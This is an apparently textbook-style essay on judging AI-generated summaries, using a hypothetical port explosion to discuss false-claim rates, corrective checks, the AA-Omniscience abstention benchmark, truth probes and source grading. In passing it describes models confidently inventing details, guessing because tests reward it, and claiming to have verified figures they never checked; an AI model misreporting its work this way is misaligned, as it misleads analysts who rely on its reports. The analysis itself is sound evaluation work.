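Nozick noted that a belief depends on a fact through intermediate links, which can arise without the fact and still produce the belief. For a summary, the links are the documents. Suppose the hospital and the fire service had both copied the ministry's list, so that all the documents wrongly gave 12 deaths. A perfect reader would repeat that error because it follows the documents faultlessly, just as it would have said 19 if they had given 19.

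If the facts can affect the output only through the documents, the rate of false claims has two parts:

$$P(\text{says } p \mid \text{not } p) = P(\text{says } p \mid D)\,P(D \mid \text{not } p) + P(\text{says } p \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D \mid \text{not } p)$$

D means that the documents report p. Suppose the documents report p 25% of the time when it is false, and the model repeats what they report 96% of the time and makes claims they don't report 8% of the time. These rates give the 30% in the example. A flawless model would lower it only to 25%. With the same model, documents that report false claims just 5% of the time would lower it to about 12%.

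Researchers can test how the model uses the documents by changing a figure in them, or the information they contain about their sources, and seeing whether the answer changes. This test doesn't measure how often the documents are wrong. To measure that, researchers need cases where someone later established the facts by other means. They can't use an answer key copied from the same documents, because it would repeat any errors in them.

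How one describes the system's method also matters. Sandy Goldberg, in a chapter that Becker and Black summarise, argues that the best description of learning from testimony includes the speaker and how she formed her belief. "The system read it in a document" covers both the registry and the reprints, while "the system read it in a registry whose clerks record each death from a certificate" gives a reason to expect that the number would have been different if fewer people had died.

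### How a new error could be corrected

The two rates measure how often a system has been right, but not why, or whether it would detect a change if the hospital revised its count tonight. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (August 2026), Reynolds addresses the second question. He uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean a pattern of support that makes success likely to carry over to similar cases. He applies the term to an "arrangement", roughly a system as set up for a given task.

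**Inherited answerability.** An output is answerable to the facts if a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model can inherit some answerability from its training text, because people wrote much of that text after measuring things and correcting one another. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability and adds that the corrections must have been aimed at the facts and their effects must survive training. A model trained on propaganda also inherits a practice of correction, but the propaganda's writers corrected their text to please an audience or a party.

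Inherited answerability stops when training ends, since later events can't affect the model. Automatic checkers, such as software tests or proof checkers, correct errors during training, but the trained model still provides no way to check whether today's death toll is right. Reynolds also expects inheritance to preserve general patterns better than exact details such as quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. A model answering from memory might correctly describe how hospitals register deaths but give a made-up reference number for the registry.

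A system has **live answerability** if a new mismatch can affect its current output, for example through a search of the registry as it stands today. Having a search tool isn't enough, because the index may be out of date, a badly cut passage may contain only half a record, and a match on wording may return text that only resembles the answer. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when it brings in nothing that constrains the claim.

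**Corrective control.** A system with a live connection to the registry may still leave errors uncorrected. To correct them, it needs five features, all connected along one path from the facts to the output.

| Feature | What it requires | How the port system could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| **Target access** | Changes in the facts reach the system. | It searches a copy of the registry saved on the first night. |
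| **Detectability** | The system can register a mismatch against some standard. | It has today's registry, but nothing compares the summary with it. |
| **Independent checking** | The check doesn't just repeat the original error. | A second model checks the summary against reprints of the ministry's statement. |
| **Attribution** | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response. | A warning reads "low quality" and doesn't point to the death toll. |
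| **Effective uptake** | The system can improve the output in time. | The reviewer sees the warning only after the report has gone out. |

Each feature comes in degrees, and Reynolds refuses to combine them into a single score because a more independent check may also give vaguer warnings. Corrective control can also be temporary. If an analyst corrects a chatbot that keeps no memory between sessions, the correction lasts only for that conversation and doesn't benefit other users.

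Reynolds measures a checker's independence by how often it repeats the system's error when the system is wrong. Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no answers wrong, and two checkers each get 20 wrong as well. The first shares 16 of the system's errors and the second shares four. Although the checkers are equally accurate, the first disagrees with only four of the system's wrong answers, while the second disagrees with 16. But the second also disagrees with 16 of the system's right answers, compared with four for the first, so someone has to review more false alarms. Reynolds therefore wants researchers to report harmful or needless interventions alongside the errors caught.

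Reynolds proposes three experiments that could refute his account. The first uses two kinds of medical question. Guidelines or records can answer the first kind, while the second needs a current measurement or judgement about a particular patient. Retrieval should mainly help with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the questions that depend on measurement. If retrieval alone helped both kinds equally, that would count against his distinction between kinds of access. The second experiment compares a checker related to the model with one trained separately, giving both the same information and matching their accuracy. The checker that shares fewer of the model's errors should correct more. The third experiment gives one system a frozen copy of a source and another live access to it, then updates the source in some trials.

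His strictest requirement concerns new combinations of tools and tasks. Researchers would describe each system's features and then predict its performance, all before seeing its results. If a simpler model using only the information supplied to the system predicted performance equally well, the account would no longer count as predictive.

Reynolds reports no tests of these predictions on real systems. He ran the planned analysis on four simulated worlds. In one, he built in an advantage for his account to see whether the analysis could find it. In another, a simpler model was enough. In the third, noisy measurements made the account useless, and in the fourth, better predictions didn't lead to better choices of what to fix. He accepts that simulations can't establish the claim. Earlier findings that he cites fit it, such as a 2021 result that retrieval reduces hallucination in conversation.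 But he already knew of them, and they fit equally well with the simpler view that systems do better with relevant information. The five features are therefore more useful for finding what a system lacks than for predicting how well it will perform.

### Whether models are indifferent to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's false claims. They borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguishes a liar, who cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care either way. As Wyatt explains in *Output first*, they define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" if not. Hicks and colleagues conclude that language models produce at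 least soft bullshit.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) defends a version that doesn't depend on a model having attitudes. He argues that the indifference to truth lies in training on human ratings, which can reward answers for sounding helpful and confident whether or not they are true. This criticism is fair when raters don't check facts, but it doesn't apply to all training, since automatic checkers reward correct answers and raters can consult records before they choose.

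Wyatt reports three objections by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) to the original claim. First, models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth to some extent, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter assumes that the model could care about the truth, as the human could, which is doubtful. Third, the claim treats every output alike. If one chatbot invents five articles and another finds real flaws in a draft, both outputs count as bullshit, although only the first is worthless. Wyatt thinks a more careful account of the process might answer the first and third objections.

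His own proposal is to judge the output without considering states of mind. A claim offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He builds on an example from Florian Cova, in which a waiter describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and the customer gets sardines in oil. The description isn't quite false, but it doesn't help the customer decide what to order.

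Unlike the account by Hicks and colleagues, Wyatt's test doesn't fault the useful comments on the draft, but it is too strict about honest error. If the registry and the log were both wrong, a summary that faithfully gave their figure would not help anyone find the true death toll. The test might then class the summary with inventions, unless the inquiry also aimed to learn what the records contain. Analysts also often can't apply the test until they know the answer, by which time they no longer need the test.

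The two rates offer a better way to put the dispute. For an analyst's purposes, a system is indifferent to whether p is true if it outputs p equally often when p is true and when p is false. By the equation, the output then leaves the analyst's prior unchanged. The same system can be indifferent on one question and not on another. For example, its answer about the death toll may depend on the facts because it found the registry, while it invents the safety inspector's name. Reynolds reaches a similar conclusion. Hicks and colleagues see a system that doesn't care about the facts, whereas he thinks the facts have no way to affect the output, and developers can provide one.

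### Whether an output is testimony

People learn most of what they know from testimony. In testimony, a speaker takes responsibility for what they assert, and the hearer has some right to complain if it proves false. If a model's output were testimony, an analyst could perhaps trust it the way they trust a colleague.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present models can't assert anything. On his view, people pass on knowledge by assertion when they cooperate, and a cooperative speaker respects the hearer by giving proper weight to what the hearer is trying to find out. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint activity owes it in return, and failing to return it takes advantage of the other person. But people don't owe this respect to language models, so models can't be showing it to people, and without it models can't cooperate or assert.

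Much of this depends on the premise that people owe models no such respect, and someone who is unsure of a model's moral status won't accept that premise. Almotahari also uses "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge, which he admits is partly a choice of terminology. On the other side, Freiman and Miller (2020) compare an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement with the same announcement from a computer. Passengers learn the gate number in the same way from both, so it is unclear why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion.

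In the airport example, passengers can rely on both announcements because the airport runs the system, has reason to keep it accurate and will hear complaints if it sends them to the wrong gate. The example therefore doesn't show that the computer vouches for anything. A summary of the port documents may have no institution keeping it accurate. The developer may publish error rates, but these measure how often the model is wrong on test questions, not how reliable it is about this explosion.

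Almotahari suggests that models may be more like reliable clocks. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from indicators, from which people can work things out. An indicator, such as a thermometer, doesn't need to be sincere. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that a system's outputs can be justified without any understanding on its part, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. They would base trust on whether the system has demonstrated competence, whether others can show its claims to be wrong, and whether it consistently behaves as a careful inquirer would. These are proposals for how developers should build and test systems, and don't show that current systems qualify.

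If outputs are indicator readings, a sentence such as "I have verified this figure against the registry" is another claim rather than a promise. The system may produce it without having checked the registry, so the analyst needs to either check the registry or have evidence of how often this happens.

The hospital clerks gave testimony when they recorded 19 deaths, and they can answer for it. Reynolds writes that a model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. If a summary names the registry, the analyst can trace the figure back to people who have that standing. The clerks still aren't responsible for the summary, because they vouched for their entries and not for the system's choice of the registry over the ministry. Nobody vouches for that choice until a person examines it and accepts it as their own.

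## Testing whether the model knows when it is wrong

A system summarizing the port documents might give the correct death toll and an invented name for the safety inspector in the same confident tone. A summary that gave the toll and marked the name as unknown would be more useful. To produce one, something in the model has to differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and that difference has to affect what it writes. Researchers have looked for such a difference in models' answers and in their internal activity.

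### A test that allows "I don't know"

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models answer when they should decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model under test gets no documents or search tools. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

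Another model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it would need to check a table to be certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

Accuracy, a, is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate, h, covers only the remaining questions:

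$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Incorrect answers therefore make up h(1 − a) of all questions. The test's main score, the index, subtracts them from the correct ones:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \big[a - h(1-a)\big]$$

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

A hallucination rate of 70% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time and otherwise declined or came close. People can easily misread this as 70% of all the model's answers being wrong, but a model with 90% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate gets only 7% of all questions wrong.

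When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong.

Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but was wrong on about 22%. Across the models whose size Jackson and colleagues could compare, larger ones were more accurate but not consistently better at declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

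Scores rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. That put its accuracy at 53%, and it still answered about 40% of the questions wrong. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 40 for Claude Fable 5, again mainly because of higher accuracy. Most of this progress came from greater knowledge in the models, which also leaves fewer questions for them to get wrong.

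In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

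Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on this version, 68%. Since its index is 46, it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions, which means a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It isn't among the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%, and the table uses 48% as an estimate. The values for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its index and its hallucination rate of 11%.

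| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index | Chance that a right-or-wrong answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if its accuracy is 48% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon would then have the same index, although Fable gives more than ten times as many wrong answers. The ratio is smaller if Argon's accuracy is below 48%, but it would still be about five even if its accuracy were close to zero, because Argon can't be wrong on more than about 4% of all questions.

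The better choice depends on whether someone checks the answers. If a colleague checks each one against a reference work, Claude Fable 5.1 is better, because it supplies 20 more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon and the colleague catches the errors. If the answers go straight into a report, Argon is better, because it adds two errors, compared with Claude Fable 5.1's 22. The last column of the table matters most to an analyst deciding whether to believe an answer.

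The scores have some limits for work like the port file. They measure memory, so they don't show whether a model would decline to name a cause that 400 documents fail to establish. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Rankings also differed by subject. When the test came out, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A score can also reflect the answers of more than one model. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes messages flagged for safety to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in about 8% of tasks across all the company's tests.

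### How large the penalty should be

Kalai and colleagues, who argued that ordinary tests have taught models to guess, also proposed a way to change the incentive, which is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing, answering earns

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

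on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, we set λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With this penalty, the average gain from answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 1, a guess at the inspector's name that has a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average.

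AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so giving an answer raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Many analysts would set a higher threshold. If we rescore the answers in the table with a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.1 falls to about −130 and Gemini 4 Argon to about 29. With no penalty, they score 68 and 48. These figures rescore existing answers, and a model told about the larger penalty might decline to answer more often.

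Kalai and colleagues want developers to state the threshold in the instructions of ordinary tests. They argue that a few special tests of hallucination can't offset the many tests that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in this direction by giving accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 − h) a weight of 5% in its overall ranking of models. But a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and receive the full 5%.

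Jackson and colleagues admit a similar problem with the index. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of 36 at launch. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, above the 0 for declining everything. But halving the penalty would lower the confidence at which answering breaks even from 50% to 33%, so the index would again reward some answers that are probably wrong. The original problem matters less now that the leading models score far above zero. It was also hypothetical, since even the model that declined most often at launch attempted 42% of the questions.

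A more serious objection is that the model under test isn't told the penalty. The instructions rank admitting ignorance above a wrong answer, but they don't specify how sure the model should be before it answers. A model that is 70% sure would gain points on average by answering, yet it could reasonably interpret the instructions as telling it to decline. Part of the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon may come from how they apply this instruction rather than how well they identify their own errors. Stating a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would remove this ambiguity. Testers could also run the same questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. A model that gave the same answers both times would not be using the threshold.

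Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the model is right and the key is wrong, the model loses the point it earned and is penalized as well, so its score is 2 points too low when the penalty is 1 and 10 points too low when the penalty is 9. A few bad questions could then decide which model ranks first, and a model that declined to answer them would gain an undeserved advantage.

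Another difficulty is that a useful reply is often neither a full answer nor a refusal. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a question about who first proposed a thought experiment involving fake barns. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. A model that replies that it doesn't know but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet gets the same zero as a model that offers no names. An analyst would usually prefer the first reply, because it leaves only two names to check. In the port case, "the documents don't establish a cause, but the fire-service log mentions welding" is likewise better than a plain refusal. Declining is even harder to define in a long summary, because a model can leave out a doubtful claim without noting the omission.

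Finally, the rule assumes that the model's estimate of p reflects how often it is right. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is "95% sure", it can obey a 90% threshold and still be wrong on 40% of those answers. Penalties give developers a reason to correct this, but they can't guarantee that the model has a usable signal of whether its answers are right.

### Looking for a signal of truth inside the model

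A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict a property such as truth. As a model processes a sentence, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list at every layer, meaning each successive step of processing. Researchers feed in statements that they know to be true or false and record these lists. They then look for a direction in the numbers that separates the two groups. In the simplest version, they average the lists for the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. The result is a direction θ. The probe scores a new statement with activity x by

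$$g(x) = \theta \cdot x + \beta$$

where the constant β sets the dividing line. A statement that scores above zero counts as true.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, then showed that a straight boundary could separate the two. They found the direction that distinguishes them by subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. These early results suggested that a falsehood might be detectable from a model's activity even when its output sounded confident. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues found that one direction wasn't enough, and added a second to account for whether a statement was affirmative or negated.

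Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most of this work rests on three mistaken assumptions:

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** A probe built this way has to call every statement true or false, including statements about which the model has learned nothing.
- **The researchers' labels match what the model has learned.** A map shows that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model may never have come across Bissau. The probe may then learn the researchers' labels instead of anything about the model's knowledge.
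- **The signal is at the last token.** In "Boston is in the US.", most probes read the activity at the full stop, although the claim is already complete at "US".

The researchers built a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. It treats a sentence as a bag of tokens, only a few of which help identify the label. The researchers first train a classifier to find the tokens that best separate one kind of statement from the rest. They then relabel those tokens, keeping only ones from the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and train a second classifier on the relabelled tokens. They repeat this for each of the three labels and combine the results into three probabilities.

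The researchers also use conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of possible labels. They choose an error rate, such as 10%, and use labelled examples to set a cutoff so that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. A set with one label is a confident prediction, a set with several shows uncertainty, and an empty set means that the statement is unlike anything the probe can classify. The guarantee holds only if new statements resemble the labelled examples.

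Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. One true statement is "The city of Mâcon is located in France." They invented names for the "neither" group (neither true nor false), as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned whether that is true, because the two places don't exist in the world or in fiction.

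The older probes, which allow only true and false, did moderately well on the topic they were trained on and worse on other topics. They often classified statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers added conformal prediction so that the probes could return "neither". When asked directly with a multiple-choice question, models tended to overuse one answer; Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. Even so, the older probes did worse than direct questioning in some settings. The new probe classified statements best overall and carried over best to new topics.

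It also supported the claim that truth and falsehood aren't opposites. If they were, the "true" and "false" directions would lie on one line, and a measure of how many independent directions they span would be close to 1. For the new probe, this measure was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2.

The researchers tested whether the direction affected what the model wrote by shifting the model's activity along it just before the end of a sentence, for instance after "The city of Riga is in". They then compared the change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. The extra effect on the correct ending, measured in standard deviations of the leftover variation, was 0.439 for the new probe, 0.411 for the probe by Bürger and colleagues and 0.155 for the simple averages. The probe by Bürger and colleagues had almost as large an effect as the new one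 but transferred poorly between topics, so a direction can influence a model's answers without being a reliable sign of truth.

These results are good evidence of a difference in how small models process statements they can assess and some they can't, but weaker evidence that a probe can detect ignorance in ordinary use. Every "neither" statement contains invented names, so the probe may be detecting strange words. A model trained before an explosion can't know whether "A welding spark caused the explosion" is true, even though all the words are familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples. They also note that they tested only short English sentences relating two things, and didn't test models as large as those leading companies sell.

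Their method doesn't fully avoid the second mistaken assumption either. They train their probe on labels from databases, and the conformal prediction guarantee covers the database's label, not what the model has learned. If the model had learned a common error about a medicine, the probe could be marked wrong for correctly detecting what the model had stored.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took statements that models' internal activity could separate into true and false, and changed their surface while keeping the meaning, for example by adding typing errors or rephrasing them. Across four families of models, five datasets and three ways of probing, the separation got worse as the statements became less like the text that models learn from. The fire-service log in the port file is full of abbreviations and codes and looks very little like an encyclopedia,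 so a probe that works on tidy sentences could fail on the log even if the model understood it.

Even a perfect probe would reveal only what is supported by the model's training or the documents it was given, and both can be wrong. It would help catch a model that writes something its own activity doesn't support, such as an invented name, but it wouldn't catch a false figure that the model took from the ministry's statement.

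### Consistency as a sign of knowledge

Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't give to people who use their models through a website. But anyone can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Models usually generate words partly at random, so a model that is guessing the inspector's name may give a different one each time, while a model that has learned the name should keep giving it.

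Farquhar and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how spread out the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

where q_k is the share of answers in group k. "Nineteen people died" and "the death toll was 19" belong to one group. If ten runs all give 19, H is zero. If six give 19 and four give 12, H is about 0.67, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. Grouping by meaning prevents harmless differences in wording from looking like doubt.

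A low value shows that the model's answers are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If a falsehood was common in the training text, the model may repeat it every time. The same happens when every run receives the same misleading documents. If ten runs are all given the ministry's statement, they will all produce 12, and their agreement is no more evidence than a single run would be.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models that gave the same correct answer every time could abandon it when the prompt included mildly distracting text. The study therefore proposes asking about the "neighbourhood" of a fact, meaning other facts that should fit with it, and counting how many of the answers are right. Models were less likely to abandon a correct answer under distraction when their answers about neighbouring facts were consistent with it. A training method based on the same idea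 reduced the brittleness of rarely mentioned facts by about 30%.

Suppose a model reports that an earlier accident happened on the same quay in 1998. An analyst could ask who ran the port then, which ship was involved, and what inquiry followed. If the model names an operator founded in 2005, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A model that invented the accident is more likely to contradict itself as the analyst asks more questions, though a fluent model can also invent details that fit together. The questions are most useful when the analyst can look up at least one answer.

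When a model fails a related question, an analyst has reason to check its original answer. The failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the original fact, since Calderon and colleagues found that models can fail to recall facts they have stored.

### Testing abstention without access to the model

An analyst can combine these ideas in a small test of the system as it will be used, with its search tool and documents attached. The material should come from past accidents that investigators have resolved. Some questions should have answers in the documents. For others, the analyst removes every passage that contains the answer, so the correct response is that the documents don't settle the question. Removing only the main report isn't enough if a newspaper article in the collection repeats its finding.

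If the system still gives the right answer after someone removes the passages that contain it, the answer probably came from the system's training data. Such a result doesn't show that the system can recognize when the documents lack an answer, so recent or little-known accidents make better test cases. Changing names and dates also helps, provided that the analyst changes them everywhere.

A small number of questions can reveal a bad system but can't prove that a system is good. If it invents nothing on 30 unanswerable questions, its true rate of invention could still be almost 10%. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is

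$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

for n questions without a failure. With 60 questions it falls to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample of those the system will face, so questions that are all about missing names reveal little about how it handles missing causes.

The same test can show how well consistency predicts a correct answer. Suppose the analyst asks 100 questions from resolved cases five times each, in separate sessions so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. On 70 questions all five answers agree, and 63 of those are right. On the other 30, the most common answer is right 12 times. The most common answer is therefore right 75% of the time overall, 90% when all five answers agree and 40% when they don't.

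The analyst can now apply the penalty rule to the model's answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, the threshold is 75%. Accepting every answer gives 75 right and 25 wrong, for a score of 75 − 3 × 25 = 0. Accepting only the answers on which all five runs agree gives 63 right and 7 wrong, for a score of 63 − 3 × 7 = 42. The analyst treats the other 30 as "I don't know", which works even if the model never declines to answer.

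The test needs to include cases where the first official figure was wrong and many outlets repeated it. Otherwise the 90% will apply only to cases where the documents were sound, and the analyst will overrate agreement in a file like the one on the port. Running a second company's model helps to the extent that it makes different errors, but it can't compensate for a search that gives both models the same eleven documents.

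The analyst can also tell the system which threshold to use and what to do below it, for example "answer only if you are at least 90% sure, and otherwise list what is missing." This kind of abstention is useful, and AA-Omniscience scores it as zero. The analyst should run the test with and without the instruction, because a system can become more cautious without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the instruction makes it decline 20 more questions, 15 of which it used to answer correctly, it loses 15 correct answers and avoids five errors. With a penalty of 3 for each error, its score stays the same.

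## Choosing which sources the model may rely on

A system can decline every question it can't answer and still report 12 deaths, if it took that figure from a document it treated as reliable. Someone has to decide which sources the system may use for the port file and how far to rely on each one. If the analyst doesn't, the developer's choices apply, because anyone who builds a system that searches the web has to choose what it fetches and cites.

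### What makes a source trustworthy

Whether a source deserves trust depends on the kind of question. The best evidence is how often its past reports on that kind of question proved correct. For example, a hospital whose death counts matched those of the final inquiry in 18 of 20 past accidents has a good record on deaths, but it may have no record on what causes explosions.

Often nobody has checked a source's record, and the analyst has to judge the source by other things, such as its access to the facts and its incentives. The registry clerk sees a certificate for each death, while the ministry's spokesperson reads out a number that someone else compiled. If the ministry was responsible for inspecting the warehouse, a low death toll would suit it, whereas the hospital gains nothing by adding or removing names. A motive to mislead doesn't make a report false. A statement against the speaker's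 own interest deserves extra weight, so if the ministry admitted that its inspectors had skipped the warehouse, the admission would very probably be true.

Analysts who count corrections against a source will end up preferring the wrong publishers. A newspaper that prints corrections every week can look less reliable than a site that never prints any, but the site has probably made mistakes too and left them uncorrected.

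Rank and popularity are poor substitutes for any of this. A minister outranks a clerk but knows less about who died. Popularity shows how many people repeated a report, and in the port file ten outlets repeated the ministry's count without making their own. In June 2025 a claim spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied it, saying its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, The Telegraph and News.com.au carried the claim anyway, despite having NewsGuard trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100. Cargolux had a motive to deny the story, but it also had flight data that neither outlet had.

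### Grading the source apart from the information

Intelligence services have long dealt with this problem by giving each report two grades, a letter for the source and a number for the information itself.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Completely reliable | **1** | Confirmed by independent sources |
| **B** | Usually reliable | **2** | Probably true |
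| **C** | Fairly reliable | **3** | Possibly true |
| **D** | Not usually reliable | **4** | Doubtful |
| **E** | Unreliable | **5** | Improbable |
| **F** | No basis for judging | **6** | No basis for judging |

An analyst might grade three of the port sources as follows.

- **The hospital registry, "19 people died": B1.** The registry has the good record described above, and the fire service compiled its own list and also reached 19.
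- **The ministry, "12 people died": C5.** Suppose the ministry's first counts in past accidents were often too low, though it later revised them. That makes it fairly reliable. The information gets a 5 because two separate records contradict it.
- **An anonymous account, "it was sabotage": F6.** Someone opened the account the day before, so it has no record, and nothing else in the file supports the claim or rules it out.

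An F means that the analyst knows nothing about the source, so it isn't a worse grade than an E. An unknown account may belong to a dock worker who saw what happened. Each grade also applies to only one kind of claim, so the registry is a B on deaths but an F on the cause of the explosion.

When the two grades are separate, an outlet's good reputation doesn't raise the grade of a bad report. An analyst using a single score for each outlet would have accepted the story about the cargo plane, but one using two grades could have given The Telegraph a B and the story a 5 once the flight data appeared. The grade for information also depends on exactly what is claimed. If the ministry's figure of 12 covers only bodies at the scene, that narrower claim may deserve a 2.

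The scheme has weak points. "Usually" and "fairly" have no fixed meaning, so two analysts can give the same source different letters. Writing "right in 18 of 20 cases" beside the letter helps. A grade of 1 requires independent sources, which makes it easy to award by mistake. A system that only counted matching documents would give a 1 to the ministry's figure, which appears eleven times. An analyst who has a model assign the grades should also have it list the evidence for each one.

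### How models rate news outlets

Most chatbots never show the analyst any such grades. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) cites leaked instructions that appear to tell popular chatbots to prefer credible sources when they search. The developers haven't confirmed this, and it is unclear how the models apply the instruction. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of a February 2026 test of six chatbots, attributes their citation patterns to engineering and legal considerations, so a chatbot may leave out a source even when the source is reliable.

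If the model rates the credibility of sources, its ratings need testing. Yang and Menczer gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sources and asked for a rating between 0 and 1, or −1 for an unfamiliar site. (The figures here come from the February 2025 revision of their study.) GPT-4o rated Reuters 1.0. Larger models returned −1 more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

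The researchers compared the models' ratings with a combined list of ratings by human experts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two raters place the outlets. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of outlets and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of outlet i. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. The average correlation between two models was 0.79, but between a model and the experts it was only 0.50. Agreement between models is thus a poor sign that they are right. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models learned similar descriptions of the outlets from shared training text. An analyst who asks a second company's model to confirm a rating may simply get the same descriptions back.

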